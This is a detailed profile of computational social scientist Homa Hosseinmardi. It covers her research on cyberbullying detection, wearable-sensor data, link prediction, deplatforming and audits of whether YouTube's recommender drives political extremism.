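# Homa Hosseinmardi: Career and Research

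## Career, posts and collaborators

Homa Hosseinmardi is a computational social scientist and an assistant professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). She trained as a computer scientist and describes working closely with sociologists, economists, political scientists and psychologists in her UCLA profile, *Homa Hosseinmardi*. People cite her mostly for two studies, from 2021 and 2024, that found little evidence for the common view that YouTube's recommendations push users towards extreme political content. A related 2020 paper by her team was cited at a US Senate hearing on social media and domestic extremism in autumn 2021, according to Ladyzhensky's *What Big Data Reveals About Online Extremism*, a profile from the University of Pennsylvania (Penn).

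Computational social science is the study of social behaviour using large datasets and methods from computer science and statistics. Much of Hosseinmardi's work concerns recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders the items a platform shows each user. Platforms seldom let outsiders inspect that software, so researchers run audits, which test how a platform's or model's system behaves from the outside. What a person sees depends on both the software and what that person has already chosen to watch. On her website, under the heading *responsible AI*, Hosseinmardi writes that it is hard to tell whether a disturbing outcome comes from the platform's design or from society, and easy to forget the human part. To separate the two, she relies heavily on panel data, records of the same people's behaviour over time, in her case mostly web browsing and television viewing.

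### From wireless networks to social ones

Hosseinmardi's first papers were two 2008 conference papers with Farshad Lahouti on wireless ad hoc networks, in which devices pass messages to one another without a base station. They studied how to send the same data to many receivers while conserving the devices' limited energy. They used network coding, in which relaying devices combine packets instead of just forwarding them. Her 2025 CV lists her as a teaching assistant in signal processing at the University of Tehran in 2009 and 2010.

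She did her doctorate in computer science at the University of Colorado Boulder from 2012 to 2015. Her first papers there, with Richard Han and Nikolaus Correll, were still about devices. They covered communication inside "computational materials", which contain many small networked computers, and a later paper covered recognising gestures from arrays of sensors. In 2014 she began to publish on cyberbullying on Instagram and Ask.fm, which became her thesis subject. Han co-authored papers on both devices and cyberbullying. The two subjects are also related, because working with either a sensor array or a social network involves inferring hidden behaviour from many noisy readings. Her profile at Penn's Computational Social Science Lab, *Homa Hosseinmardi*, lists advances in sensing technology and large-scale data as motivations for her research.

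From 2015 to 2017 she worked at Danaher Labs, part of the US science and medical technology group Danaher. Her title was research scientist according to her CVs and data scientist according to her Penn profile. Alongside this job she continued to work on her earlier subject, co-founding a CyberSafety Research Center at Boulder and helping to organise the first international workshop on computational methods for cybersafety in 2016.

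### Wearable sensors at USC

In 2017 Hosseinmardi became a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. She worked there with Kristina Lerman and Emilio Ferrara, computer scientists who study human behaviour through data. Together they researched what sensors can reveal about people's health, mood and performance. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, helped fund the work.

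Data of this kind have three dimensions: people, measurements and days. A table with three dimensions is a tensor, and tensor factorization breaks it into a small number of patterns. For person *i*, measurement *j* and day *k*, the method approximates the recorded value as

$$x_{ijk} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_r \, u_{ir} \, v_{jr} \, t_{kr}$$

Here *R* is the number of patterns and λ is the overall weight of each. The other three terms measure how strongly the person belongs to the pattern (*u*), how much the measurement contributes to it (*v*) and how active the pattern is on that day (*t*). An analyst could average over the days or the people first and use simpler tools, but that would lose the connection between who did what and when.

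In *Discovering Hidden Structure in High Dimensional Human Behavioral Data via Tensor Factorization* (2019), Hosseinmardi, Kao and colleagues analyzed phone data from 48 Dartmouth College students over one term, using 85 daily measurements such as minutes of walking, silence and darkness. They settled on three patterns and gave the method no information about the calendar. The first pattern rose through the term, as did the students' self-reported studying. The second dropped after the first week and rose sharply around a campus party weekend. Students most strongly tied to it had lower grades than the rest and scored higher on extraversion than those most strongly tied to the first. The third followed assignment deadlines. Each comparison used only the top quarter of the students, or 12 people, and the researchers labeled the patterns after looking at the calendar.

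*Tensor Embedding* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2018) used data from about 50 staff at a large university hospital, the first wave of participants in a study called TILES. Participants wore a Fitbit wristband around the clock and, during shifts, an undershirt or bra with sensors in the fabric. The devices recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, steps and sleep, among other things, and the team turned these into 1,225 measurements. The outcomes to predict came from surveys and included job performance, personality, anxiety and sleep quality.

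Ordinary factorization finds the largest patterns in the data, which may be unrelated to an outcome such as anxiety, so the team built the outcome into the method. For each outcome, the algorithm computes how every measurement on every day varies with that outcome across people. It finds the pair of patterns, one across days and one across measurements, that best captures this covariation, gives each person a score on the pair, subtracts it from the data and repeats. It then keeps only the measurements with the most weight, runs again, and passes the people's scores to a regression.

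The model beat three rival methods on 21 of 29 outcomes in the hospital and student data, but its accuracy was modest. The better version explained 19% of the variation between hospital staff on a test of abstract reasoning, and no method could predict some of the outcomes at all. About 60% of the values in the hospital table were missing, and the team filled the gaps with averages. The study later grew to 212 workers followed for ten weeks, according to *Modeling inter-individual differences in ambulatory-based multimodal signals via metric learning*.

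### Predicting missing links

At ISI she also worked on a network science problem with Amir Ghasemian and Aaron Clauset, both from Boulder. ISI hosted Ghasemian, her co-author since the 2014 paper on Ask.fm, during the project. He contributed expertise in statistical inference on networks and has since worked on both of her YouTube studies. Clauset, a computer scientist with posts at Boulder and the Santa Fe Institute, had long studied the structure of complex networks and later joined the 2021 YouTube study.

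Most maps of real networks have gaps, because people hide friendships and laboratories have not tested every pair of proteins. Link prediction means guessing which unconnected pairs are actually connected. In *Stacking Models for Nearly Optimal Link Prediction in Complex Networks* (2019), Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared 203 predictors on 548 networks, including social, biological and transport networks. They hid a random fifth of each network's links and scored every predictor by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a hidden link above a pair with no link. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the paper in 2020.

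No single predictor was best on every network. Counting two people's shared friends, for instance, works well in social networks, but similar measures work less well in other kinds of network. So the team "stacked" the predictors by training another model to choose which ones to rely on for each kind of pair. The best stacked model averaged 0.87 across all the networks, against 0.84 for the best single method. Stacking scored 0.98 on social networks but only 0.83 on biological and technological ones. The phrase "nearly optimal" in the title is based mainly on results from artificial networks, where the team could calculate the best possible score. The best stacked model came within 0.04 of that score on average.

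The gain from 0.84 to 0.87 is small. Precision, the share of predicted links that are real, improved much more, from 0.13 to 0.48, though the stacked model also found fewer of the hidden links. But *Assessment of community efforts to advance network-based prediction of protein–protein interactions* tested four stacked models on protein networks, and none did significantly better than individual methods.

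### Penn and the Computational Social Science Lab

Hosseinmardi's CVs differ on how her time at USC ended. The September 2021 CV lists her at ISI from 2017 to 2019 and then at Penn. The December 2023 and 2025 CVs end the fellowship in 2018 and add a job in 2019 as a machine learning scientist at the bank Capital One. The later account is probably right, since it covers the same years in more detail and she has kept to it. The link-prediction paper, posted in September 2019, still lists her at ISI, but authors often give the institution where they did the work.

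Most likely, Hosseinmardi joined Duncan Watts's group at Penn in 2019 and the group became the Computational Social Science Lab (CSSLab) two years later. Ladyzhensky has her joining the CSSLab in 2019, but The Daily Pennsylvanian (2021), the student newspaper, reported that Watts started the lab in March 2021. Watts's Penn professorship took effect on 1 July 2019, according to Lerner (2019), in *Duncan Watts Appointed Penn Integrates Knowledge University Professor*. Three Penn schools formally set up the lab in March 2021, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Duncan Watts Launches Computational Social Science Lab*. Hosseinmardi was a postdoctoral fellow until 2020 and then a senior research associate until 2024.

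Watts has a physics degree and a doctorate in mechanics. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Duncan Watts*, he was a professor of sociology at Columbia University and then spent twelve years at Yahoo and Microsoft. He brought expertise in social science and a way of getting data on a scale that few academics have. He argues in the University of Pennsylvania's *Penn’s Scientific Method Man* that social scientists should build shared infrastructure, as astronomers do with telescopes.

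Hosseinmardi has led the Penn Media Accountability Project (PennMAP), a CSSLab project on media bias and misinformation. In 2021, Ladyzhensky described the project as building a system to analyse tens of terabytes of television, radio and web content. He also described it as following panels of about 500,000 media consumers to learn how what people watch and read affects what they believe.

David Rothschild and Markus Mobius, economists from Microsoft Research, joined the 2021 YouTube study and a 2022 study of partisan news diets. Rothschild's background is in polling and forecasting, and Mobius's is in the economics of social networks. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West, from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, worked on the 2024 YouTube study. Horta Ribeiro had already studied what happens when banned online communities move elsewhere, and the Penn panels let him follow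 individuals as they moved.

In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* (2023), Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied the shutdown of Parler, a social network associated with the American far right. Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and it stayed offline until 25 February. The data came from the Nielsen Company, which pays people to let it track their devices. The team took 344 panel members who had used Parler in December 2020 and 652 similar members who had used other fringe sites but little or no Parler, and compared how the two groups' behaviour changed. The shutdown raised Parler users' chance of visiting other fringe sites on a given day by 10.9 percentage points on desktop computers and 15.9 on phones. This roughly made up for the lost visits to Parler, so the net effect on fringe activity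 was small and not statistically significant. The finding concerns the removal of a whole platform at a time of unusual political unrest, and bans on individuals may work differently. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that such bans reduced the online attention those influencers received.

### UCLA

In 2023 and 2024 Hosseinmardi was also a visiting scholar at the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes. She moved to UCLA in 2024, to a joint post in the Communication Department and DataX. UCLA launched DataX in 2021 to hire faculty and spread data science across the campus, with $10 million for its first three years, according to the Daily Bruin's *DataX initiative focuses on improving data science literacy among students* (2021). She remains a visiting scholar at the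 CSSLab, and Ghasemian is now a visiting scholar at UCLA.

At UCLA she directs the OASIS (Online and AI Systems' Integrity and Safety) Lab. Her website's current research page, the Computational Social Science Lab's *projects*, still lists platform audits and media studies. It also lists work on how persuasive AI agents are, and safety tests of large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that are trained on text and can follow written instructions.

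Google, which owns YouTube, has supported some of Hosseinmardi's research. Her CVs from 2023 onwards list a $20,000 Google award, on which she was a co-investigator, for modelling how YouTube users produce and consume news. Her website also lists a Google Cloud award for 2025–26. In September 2023 she spoke in YouTube's speaker series on fairness and safety. The sums she discloses are small for research of this kind, but they are relevant to anyone weighing her findings on YouTube.

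Hosseinmardi's main newer collaborator is Upasana Dutta, a doctoral student at Penn whom she has mentored. Dutta works on using LLMs to label political content in quantities too large to label by hand. She is the first author of *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), written with Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and Watts. Hosseinmardi's other recent line of work with LLMs, in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026), uses them to reorder recommendations.

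## Doctoral research on cyberbullying

Hosseinmardi's 2015 thesis, *Multimodal Labeling and Characterization of Social Network Data*, is about detecting and predicting cyberbullying. It starts from the fact that software cannot recognise bullying from a list of bad words. Friends swear at each other affectionately, and people who defend a victim often swear at the bully. A cruel comment may contain no swear word, or make sense only next to the photo above it. Whether a remark belongs to a pattern of bullying depends on the image, the rest of the thread and the people involved. "Multimodal" means using these different kinds of data together.

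She worked with Richard Han, Shivakant Mishra and Qin Lv, computer science professors at Boulder, and with Rahat Ibn Rafiq, another doctoral student. Sabrina Arredondo Mattson, from the university's Institute of Behavioral Science, supplied the social science expertise. The computer science department gave Hosseinmardi its Outstanding Research Award in May 2015, according to her CV.

### Ask.fm and the trouble with word lists

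The group began with Ask.fm, a site popular with teenagers where people post questions on each other's profiles, anonymously by default. In *Towards Understanding Cyberbullying Behavior in a Semi-Anonymous Social Network*, Hosseinmardi, Han and colleagues (2014) collected about 30,000 profiles and searched the most-liked questions on each for negative and positive words. Ask.fm hid who followed whom, so the team built a network from public likes. Profiles with at least three negative questions and no positive ones received 1.59 likes per answer, compared with 2.58 for profiles with more than ten positive questions. The owners of the negative profiles also gave the fewest likes. The data cannot show whether isolation attracts abuse or results from it. They also exclude abuse that owners ignored, because questions appeared on the site only after the owner answered them.

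A second paper, *A Comparison of Common Users across Instagram and Ask.fm* (Hosseinmardi, Li and colleagues, 2014), compared about 8,000 people who used both sites. On average, 7.2% of what others posted to these people on Ask.fm contained a negative word, against 4.8% on Instagram. Ask.fm allows anonymous questions, but questions from named users contained more negative words than anonymous ones did. When the researchers read some of the profiles, they found that many of the named users were defending the profile's owner or were close friends swearing affectionately, while some of the anonymous posts were truly abusive. Counting words was therefore misleading about who was doing harm, and the team concluded that people would have to read and label the posts.

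### Labelling Instagram threads

The Instagram study did this and also distinguished cyberaggression from cyberbullying, which most earlier research had not done. Cyberaggression is any use of digital media to intentionally harm another person. Cyberbullying also requires repetition and an imbalance of power, such as when a group targets one user.

In *Prediction of Cyberbullying Incidents on the Instagram Social Network*, Hosseinmardi, Mattson and colleagues (2015) used snowball sampling, starting from one random account and following its connections outwards until they had 41,000 accounts. About 25,000 were public, with some 3.2 million posts in total. The team treated each post and its comments as one thread, and kept the 697,000 threads in which someone other than the owner had used a profane word. They then limited these to threads with at least 15 comments, so that a reader could judge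 repetition, and drew 2,218 at random.

Workers on CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing site for small online tasks, labelled the threads. Five workers viewed each thread's image and comments together and answered two yes-or-no questions, which are given in *Analyzing Labeled Cyberbullying Incidents on the Instagram Social Network* (Hosseinmardi, Mattson and colleagues, 2015). For aggression, they judged whether the thread contained at least one negative comment or other content meant to harm someone. For bullying, they judged whether it contained repeated negativity against a victim who could not easily defend themselves. Workers had to pass a quiz before starting, and further test questions screened out careless workers during the task.

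A thread counted as bullying if at least three of the five workers said it was. CrowdFlower also weighted each vote by the worker's record on the test questions, and the team dropped threads whose weighted agreement was under 60%. That left 1,954 threads, 29% of them bullying. In about 40% of the threads, no worker saw any bullying, even though every thread contained profanity.

Bullying became more common as the share of negative comments in a thread rose to about 60%, and less common above that. The most profane threads were typically arguments about sport or politics, talk about tattoos, or banter between friends rather than bullying.

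Several other features did go with bullying:

- **Timing:** about 40% of comments in bullying threads came within an hour of the previous one, against 30% in other threads.
- **Language:** words about anger, the body and sex were more than 1.4 times as common in bullying threads. Words like "she" and "they" were about 1.3 times as common, while "I" was rarer.
- **Likes:** bullying threads averaged 7,029 likes and the others 9,684. The paper's text describes a fourfold gap, which does not match these averages.
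- **Images:** three quarters of the few images showing drugs had bullying in their threads. Images of food, bikes and tattoos seldom did.

The number of followers an account had, and the number it followed, did not differ reliably between the two groups.

### Detection and prediction

Detection means recognising bullying in comments already posted, while prediction means estimating, when someone posts a photo, whether bullying will follow. Moderators could use detection to clean up threads and prediction to decide where to look before the harm is done.

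Two measures describe how well a classifier does either job. Precision, also used in the link-prediction study, is here the share of flagged threads that are bullying. Recall is the share of bullying threads that the classifier flags. Suppose 29 of 100 threads are bullying, and a classifier flags 32 threads, 23 of them correctly. Its precision is 23/32, or 0.72, and its recall is 23/29, or 0.79. It has raised nine false alarms and missed six bullying threads. The team's main detector had similar precision and recall.

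That detector was a linear support vector machine, which learns a weight for each feature to separate two groups as cleanly as possible. Its features were the words and word pairs in the comments. The predictor was a maximum-entropy classifier, which turns weighted features into a probability. For prediction, the team added 1,142 labelled threads with no profanity, because whether people will swear isn't known in advance. Of the resulting 3,096 threads, 18% were bullying.

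| Task | Information used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Words and word pairs in comments | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Detection | Image content, account and post data, no comments | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Prediction | Image content | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Prediction | Image content, account data | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Prediction | The same, plus posting time | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Prediction | The same, plus caption | 0.62 | 0.76 |
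| Prediction | The same, plus first 5 comments | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Prediction | The same, plus first 10 comments | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Prediction | The same, plus first 15 comments | 0.72 | 0.77 |

Adding images and account data to the comments did not meaningfully improve detection, but the extra data were essential for prediction, where there are no comments to read. Image content alone was nearly useless for prediction. Its precision was 0.21, barely better than the 0.18 that flagging every thread would achieve.

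The prediction result of 0.62 and 0.76 is the more original one, but also the less reliable. The published percentages imply about 567 bullying threads in the first batch and about 557 in the combined set, so, allowing for rounding, nearly all the bullying must come from the first batch. The second batch contained only threads without profanity. The predictor may therefore have learned partly to distinguish posts that attract swearing from those that do not, which is easier than predicting bullying. It also relied on people to describe each image, so it could not have run automatically. Some threads had only about 15 comments, so the version that used the first 15 would sometimes have used almost the whole thread.

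### How far the results carry

The share of bullying in a sample strongly affects precision, and the Boulder samples contained far more abuse than Instagram as a whole. The team's earlier paper, *Detection of Cyberbullying Incidents on the Instagram Social Network* (Hosseinmardi, Mattson and colleagues, 2015), used 998 threads in which more than 40% of other people's comments contained a negative word. Of the threads with clear enough labels, 52% were bullying. A classifier using text, images and account data reached a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.87. The later study used a less extreme sample, and its best detectors scored much lower.

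The share of correct alerts would fall further on an unfiltered site. If 2% of threads were bullying and the detector made errors at the same rates as in the worked example, it would catch about 16 of the 20 bullying cases in 1,000 threads. It would also raise about 124 false alarms, so only about one alert in nine would be right. The 2% is only an illustration, because nobody can estimate the true rate from a sample chosen for its profanity. Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge that their detector is designed only for threads with at least one profane word.

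The labels are usable but noisy. The workers' agreement on bullying had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also applied the aggression and bullying labels to mostly the same threads, with a correlation of 0.9 between the votes for each. An outsider reading one thread can see repetition but can hardly know who holds power over whom at school. Mishra made a similar point in CU Boulder's *Researchers Tackle Cyberbullying*, saying that the language of bullying is social and cultural and that even the team's own labellers might not understand it.

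The sample is also an odd one for studying teenagers. It leaves out the 39% of accounts that were private, and the accounts behind the labelled threads averaged more than 400,000 followers. In the earlier study, many of the selected posts came from singers, other celebrities, tattoo artists and local personalities. Abuse of a celebrity by strangers may look quite different from abuse of a pupil by classmates. When the team went back for the images in that study, 205 of the 1,203 selected threads were no longer available, and victims may well be quicker to delete the worst ones.

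### Vine, BullyAlert and later research

The group repeated the approach on Vine, a site for six-second videos that has since closed. Rafiq led this work, with Hosseinmardi as a co-author. For *Analysis and detection of labeled cyberbullying instances in Vine* (2016), CrowdFlower workers labelled videos and their comments for aggression and bullying, then recorded what each video showed and which emotions it expressed. Rafiq reported in his thesis, *Scalable and Timely Detection of Cyberbullying in Online Social Networks* (2018), that combining video features with text greatly improved detection. The Instagram study found no such gain from images, so the value of multimodal data seems to depend on the platform and the features used.

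Much of this research ran under the name of the CU CyberSafety Research Center. Hosseinmardi's CV lists her as a co-founder of the center, while CU Boulder names Mishra, Han and Lv as the founders. Her Penn profile at the Computational Social Science Lab describes her as an external researcher there. These accounts may be compatible if she helped set up the center as a student and the college credited only its professors.

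In 2018 the group released BullyAlert, a free Android app that warned parents when their children were bullied on Instagram and adapted to what each parent considered bullying. The group had also designed a system for monitoring whole networks, which CU Boulder's *Squashing cyberbullying* compares to hospital triage. The system quickly scans comments, then moves suspicious threads to the front of the queue for further checks and harmless ones to the back. The group reported that it used a fifth of the computing resources of existing tools and could raise a warning within two hours of abuse starting. Hosseinmardi, by then at USC, co-authored the study behind the system, but Mishra's *CyberSafety* does not list her as a co-author of the 2020 paper on the app.

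The system's reported accuracy was 70%, but that figure means little unless we know what share of the test data was bullying. In the labelled Instagram sample, 71% of cases were not bullying, so a program that never raised an alert would have been right 71% of the time.

The datasets have outlasted the classifiers. *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the Instagram and Vine collections among the datasets that contain whole threads. Most cyberbullying datasets still consist of single sentences, which cannot show repetition. Only a handful of thread-level datasets exist in English, according to *SCCD* (2025), which introduced the first public one in Chinese.

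Large language models have reduced the need for thousands of labelled examples. In tests on Chinese posts, *Chinese Cyberbullying Detection* (2025) found that these models performed well and improved substantially when given only a few examples. BERT, an older language model, reached 63% accuracy after training on 600 examples.

In 2015, Hosseinmardi's team wanted labels that would distinguish a victim's defenders from the bullies, since both may be abusive. At USC, she co-authored a 2019 paper on social roles in cyberbullying. Researchers at Loyola University Chicago and their collaborators have since tested commercial language models on identifying these roles and trained smaller classifiers to do it. In 2026, they reported on their project page, *Interdisciplinary Models to Identify and Understand Cyberbullying*, that telling bullies, victims, defenders and bystanders apart still depends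 heavily on the surrounding conversation. In a second 2026 study, of more than 32,000 pairs of Instagram comments, the same group found that one bullying comment substantially raises the odds that the next will be bullying.

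## Two studies of YouTube and political extremism

At Penn, Hosseinmardi began studying what a platform shows its users, after earlier work on how users treat one another. By then, many journalists and academics believed that YouTube was radicalising people. They thought it held viewers' attention by recommending slightly more extreme videos each time, so that someone who started with an ordinary video could end up watching white nationalists or conspiracy theorists. Critics call this a "rabbit hole". The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the *New York Times* in 2018 that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". YouTube has said that recommendations account for 70% of viewing time, so even a slight bias in them could matter.

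Anecdotes cannot settle whether YouTube's recommender leads people to extremism, because a site with two billion users will have some who slid into it by accident and others who went looking for it. The rabbit-hole account is true only if people's viewing becomes more extreme and the recommender causes the change. Hosseinmardi's 2021 study mostly tests whether viewing changes, and her 2024 study tests the recommender.

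### What 300,000 Americans watched

For *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2021), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues used Nielsen's records of the web addresses that 309,813 Americans visited on desktop computers from January 2016 to December 2019. The records included about 21 million YouTube video views and the same people's visits to other sites.

The team merged two earlier research groups' labels for 974 political channels into six categories: far left, left, centre, anti-woke, right and far right. Each video took its channel's label. "Anti-woke" channels define themselves mainly by opposition to progressive social justice movements. Their owners often claim to be liberal or to have no ideology, but some invite far-right guests and barely challenge them, so critics suspected these channels of leading viewers to the far right.

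A fifth of the videos had become unavailable by the time the team looked them up, some because YouTube had closed channels such as InfoWars. Leaving these videos out could have hidden the most extreme viewing, so the team trained a classifier to infer the missing labels, partly from what people watched and read just before and after.

News of every kind made up 11% of viewing time, and most of it came from mainstream sources. Each month the team grouped people by the category they mostly watched. The far-right group averaged 0.05% of users, compared with 0.63% for the left group, and it shrank slightly after late 2016. Its members watched more, though, and far-right videos rose from 0.17% of all viewing time in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019. Anti-woke videos rose from 0.31% to 1.02%. Despite these small shares, about 335,000 Americans watched some far-right content in an average month, and 764,000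 watched some anti-woke content.

The team found no clear evidence that the anti-woke group was a gateway to the far-right group. On average, 2% of the anti-woke group moved to the far-right group each month, while 6% of the far-right group moved the other way. These percentages don't show which flow involved more people, because the anti-woke group grew much larger than the far-right one.

Three further tests looked for signs of the recommender at work:

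- **Browsing elsewhere.** People in the right and far-right groups were about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites. People in the anti-woke group were 2.2 times as likely. Their tastes clearly extended beyond YouTube, although YouTube could have helped to form them.
- **Routes to a video.** About 36% of far-right views came straight after another YouTube video, and 41% came from an outside website. The team treated the 36% as the share that recommendations might explain. But YouTube's homepage also consists largely of recommendations, and it accounted for another 8%.
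- **Position in a session.** A session is a run of YouTube visits without a long break. If recommendations led people step by step towards the far right, far-right videos should cluster late in long sessions. In sessions of at least 20 videos they were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the start, and they were no more common in longer sessions.

The session test is good evidence against a drift toward far-right videos within one sitting. It is weaker evidence about the homepage, because far-right videos offered there at the start of every visit would not cluster late in sessions. Sidebar recommendations also had little chance to influence viewing in most sessions, since 80% contained a single video.

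The larger problem is that Nielsen recorded the videos people opened but not the ones YouTube recommended. Someone who ignored twenty far-right recommendations would have the same record as someone who received none. Nor can researchers tell from the records what anyone would have watched without recommendations. People who watched four far-right videos in a session went on to watch about 31 seconds more far-right content a day than similar people who never watched more than one per session. Without data on recommendations, Hosseinmardi and colleagues could not tell whether YouTube had reacted to the burst or the viewers had become more interested.

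### Counterfactual bots

To separate these explanations, the team needed to see what YouTube would recommend to a particular person who stopped choosing videos. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues built automated accounts to do this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024). They took histories of 120 consecutive videos from a newer Nielsen panel covering October 2021 to December 2022, and ran the experiments in early 2023.

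Four logged-in bots first watch the same 60 videos from one real history, so that YouTube has the same information about each of them. The control bot then watches the real user's next 60 videos. The other three bots ignore the history and follow fixed rules for 60 videos:

- The "up next" bot always takes the first video in the sidebar.
- The "random sidebar" bot picks any of the top 30 videos in the sidebar.
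- The "random homepage" bot picks any of the top 15 videos on the homepage.

Every video takes the partisan score of its channel. The average score is 0, positive scores lean right, and the standard deviation is 0.08. The team counted anything more than two standard deviations to the right, or above 0.16, as far right. It then defined the user's preference as

$$\hat{y}^{\text{pref}} = y^{\text{control}} - y^{\text{alg}}$$

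where the first term on the right is the score of what the real user watched and the second is the score of what the rule-following bot watched.

Suppose a user's second 60 videos average 0.20 and the "up next" bot's average 0.14. The preference is 0.06, meaning that the user chose videos further to the right than the recommender would have led them to. If the bot's videos had averaged 0.25 instead, the preference would be −0.05, and following the recommender would have led to more extreme videos than the user chose. The rabbit-hole account predicts negative preferences.

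The experiment used 125 viewing histories, called "focal users". Thirty-two were centrist and 93 were far-right, ranging from light to heavy far-right viewing. Far-right histories made up 1.12% of the full collection, so a random sample would have included very few. The team drew the far-right histories from a pool of 144, which came from 90 people. It ran each experiment up to three times because YouTube's recommendations vary even between identical accounts. This produced 1,304 trajectories, each of which was a single bot's run of 120 videos.

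| Rule | Estimated preference | Confidence interval | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up next | 0.029 | 0.027 to 0.032 | 0.36 |
| Random sidebar | 0.016 | 0.013 to 0.019 | 0.20 |
| Random homepage | 0.047 | 0.045 to 0.050 | 0.59 |

All three estimates are positive, so the recommended paths were less partisan than the real ones. The estimates come from a regression that also includes the number of centrist, right and far-right videos in the first half, so they are not simple averages. Each extra far-right video in the first half widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so thirty would add 0.06 to 0.09, or about one standard deviation. For centrist users the gap was small. The gap did not change as the bots went further into the second half, so there was no sign of a gradual slide toward more partisan videos.

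The result held in an experiment with far-left histories, and in another where the bots subscribed to the heaviest far-right viewers' favourite channels. The bots also helped explain the earlier finding about bursts. After a real user watched several far-right videos in quick succession, the gap between the user's viewing and the recommendations generally widened, which suggests that the burst marked a change in the user's interests.

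A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's viewing changes. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist history. Within about 30 videos, the sidebar recommendations looked like those of a user who had always been centrist. Someone who watches two videos a day would take about two weeks to watch that many. A longer far-right history of 120 videos did not slow the change in the sidebar. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos 90 videos after the switch.

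### Separating choice from supply

The main difficulty is that the control path also reflects recommendations, since the real users found some of their videos through YouTube's homepage and sidebar. If a sidebar had 30 videos, five of them far-right, and a user always clicked one of the five, a bot choosing at random would pick a far-right video only one time in six. The formula would register this as a strong user preference and a moderating recommender, even though YouTube had recommended every far-right video the user watched.

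The experiment compares users' actual choices with passively following YouTube's recommendations. It does not estimate what they would have watched without any recommendations, a comparison that Hosseinmardi and colleagues say earlier research lacked. It also counts any tastes formed by recommendations in earlier years as the user's own. Still, the result is strong evidence against the simplest version of the rabbit hole theory, in which people reach extremism just by letting the next video play.

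Scoring by channel adds uncertainty because individual videos may be more or less extreme than the channel as a whole. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with existing lists of left- and right-wing channels, and a fifth of the videos had no score. The scoring system covers about 7.5 million channels, most of which are probably not political, so a bot that moved from far-right commentary to cooking videos would probably count as having become more moderate.

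The records leave out phones, although the 2021 study found that phone users were about twice as likely as desktop users to visit YouTube in a given month. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and YouTube may respond differently to viewing at a normal pace.

Neither study can show what YouTube was recommending when Tufekci made her original accusation, and nobody can now rebuild the system from that time. The 2021 study covers the years before YouTube changed its recommender in 2019, but its data did not include recommendations. The 2024 study measured recommendations, but only after the change, which YouTube said cut viewing of "borderline" content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70%.

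### Rival audits

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues reached conclusions that sound quite different in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023). They trained 100,000 logged-out bots by having each watch 100 videos from one of five political positions, ranging from very left to very right. The first video on the homepage then matched the position of very-left bots 58% of the time and very-right bots 65.5% of the time.

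The bots next followed the "up next" recommendations for 20 videos. The very-right videos that YouTube served to very-right bots became only slightly more extreme, moving from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the share of recommendations from channels listed as "problematic" rose from 1.2% to 2.5% by the tenth video, and 36% of the bots encountered at least one such channel. The list is broad, including socialist channels and many that Hosseinmardi's team would call anti-woke, as well as white nationalist and conspiracy channels.

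In the introduction to their 2024 paper, Hosseinmardi and colleagues argued that slanted recommendations in this kind of audit do not show that the recommender causes slanted viewing, because a user who ignored the recommendations might watch something just as slanted. They also objected that the bots in such audits watch far more extreme material than any real person does. In their own tests, they found that YouTube treats logged-out visitors differently from logged-in ones. Haroon and colleagues consider it an error to give every video on a channel the same score, and they scored each video separately, based on the politics of the Twitter users who shared it.

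The two sets of results are more compatible than they look. In the audit by Haroon and colleagues, the recommendations leaned the same way as the training videos but less strongly. A far-right viewer can receive mostly right-wing recommendations that are still milder than what they already watch. This will trouble someone worried about one-sided news but may reassure someone worried about viewers becoming more extreme.

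Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, studied 1,181 Americans who installed a browser extension in the second half of 2020. The extension saved the recommendations on the pages they viewed, which were data that both of Hosseinmardi's studies lacked. About 6% of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on such videos. Most views of these videos came from people who already subscribed to an extremist channel, and about half of the views followed a visit to another website.

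Chen and colleagues also defined a rabbit hole strictly, as following a recommendation to a more extreme kind of channel without subscribing to that channel or any other of its kind. Only 3% of participants did this, in 0.01% of all video visits. This is the most direct support for Hosseinmardi's conclusion, because it comes from real people and the recommendations they saw. However, the study came after the 2019 changes, and Chen and colleagues note that YouTube may have radicalised the most susceptible people before then. Some participants may also have first found the channels they subscribed to through a recommendation.

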